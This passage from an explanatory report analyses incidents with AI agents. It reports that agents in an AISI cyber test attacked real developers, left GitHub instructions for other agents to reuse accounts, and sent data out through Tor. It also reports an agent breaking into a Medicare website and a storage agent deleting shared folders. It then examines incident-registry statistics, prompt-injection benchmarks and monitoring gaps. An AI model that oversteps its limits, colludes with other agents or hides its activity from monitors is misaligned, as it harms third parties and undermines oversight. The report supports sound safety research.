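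The intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs might therefore have gone differently without an earlier one.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid contacting people or limit their internet use. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The figure of one in five is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers during ordinary office tasks. Within the test conditions, it is still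 more reliable than a count of complaints, because AISI searched all 122 runs instead of waiting for someone to report a problem.

### Late discovery

AISI found the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

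OpenAI's Medicare case shows that a longer delay makes an incident harder to investigate. The agent that tried several routes into the Australian Medicare website gained access in June 2026. The access was not discovered until August, and the report followed in September. Looking for other cases required a resource-intensive search of old logs.

Such a search is possible only if the logs still exist. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years for detected violations of its policies. Under a 30-day rule, the record of any run in June would be gone by the end of July. The longer period doesn't help, because it applies only after somebody has detected a violation.

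Delay also lets the harm accumulate. If the storage agent deletes about one shared folder a night across the 200 offices, a company that takes 60 days to notice loses about 60 folders.

After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need about 6,700 hours to read them all. A model can do the first pass, but if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, people still have about 400 to check.

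Searching for effects often takes less work than searching for suspicious text. The storage company could query the storage service for every deleted folder that more than one team had used in the past year. OpenAI could similarly search its network records for connections to government websites. These searches find only effects that someone thinks to look for, so they complement a broader scan but can't replace it.

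### The Agent Incident Registry

The public record leaves out incidents that nobody discovers and most of those that companies keep to themselves. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected incidents that became public in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

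The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Replit's deletion of a live database is in the first category, and EchoLeak is in the second because no customer is known to have suffered. How an event became public largely determines which category it falls into:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
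| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on which publications are included, so it does not measure how often agents cause harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

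Counts of records can't show how often agents fail either, because

records = runs × P(incident in a run) × P(someone notices) × P(someone publishes).

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates or rank vendors because they don't know how many runs the agents made or how likely an incident is to become public. Suppose one agent causes 100 incidents in ten million runs, while another causes 10 in 10,000. If a fifth of these become public, the registry has 20 records for the first agent and two for the second, although the first is 100 times safer per run. Kumar and colleagues also count a whole campaign as one record, however many victims it had.

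### An apparent effect of autonomy

The registry seems to show that harm increases with autonomy. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the records for each group come from different kinds of source. Dividing them into events from real use (attacks and failures without an attacker) and researchers' findings (disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations) gives:

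| Autonomy | Share of records from real use | Harm among events from real use | Harm among researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Events from real use nearly always involve harm, whatever the agent's autonomy, and researchers' findings almost never do. Most of the increase from 8% to 54% therefore reflects where the records came from, which confounds the apparent link between autonomy and harm. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, for example by giving people less time to step in, but these records are not enough to tell, because only two of the events from real use involved an agent that needed approval.

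### Finding gaps in tests

The registry is more useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every test hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's result. If the tools are matched to the closest kinds of product, the tests cover office assistants, browser agents and coding agents, which are three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces (the types of system involved in an event).

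All 1,054 InjecAgent tests involve an attacker, because the benchmark's purpose is to test planted instructions. But the registry also has 92 failures that had no attacker, including destructive shell commands and posts that nobody asked for. A company that used only InjecAgent could get a perfect score for the storage agent and still not know whether the agent deletes shared folders by mistake. A better test for accidental deletion would leave out the attacker and vary the folders, permissions and workload.

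The number of records for each kind of failure partly reflects what researchers like to publish, so it shouldn't decide how many tests each kind gets. The labels are also uncertain. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so we don't know how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry shows.

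The registry also shows that little of the evidence an investigator would need becomes public. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's level of tool access is "unknown" in every one. Developers have many of these details and know how many runs their agents make. A regulator that collected both the details and the run counts could calculate failure rates for similar agents doing similar work, provided it also checked how many incidents each developer was missing.
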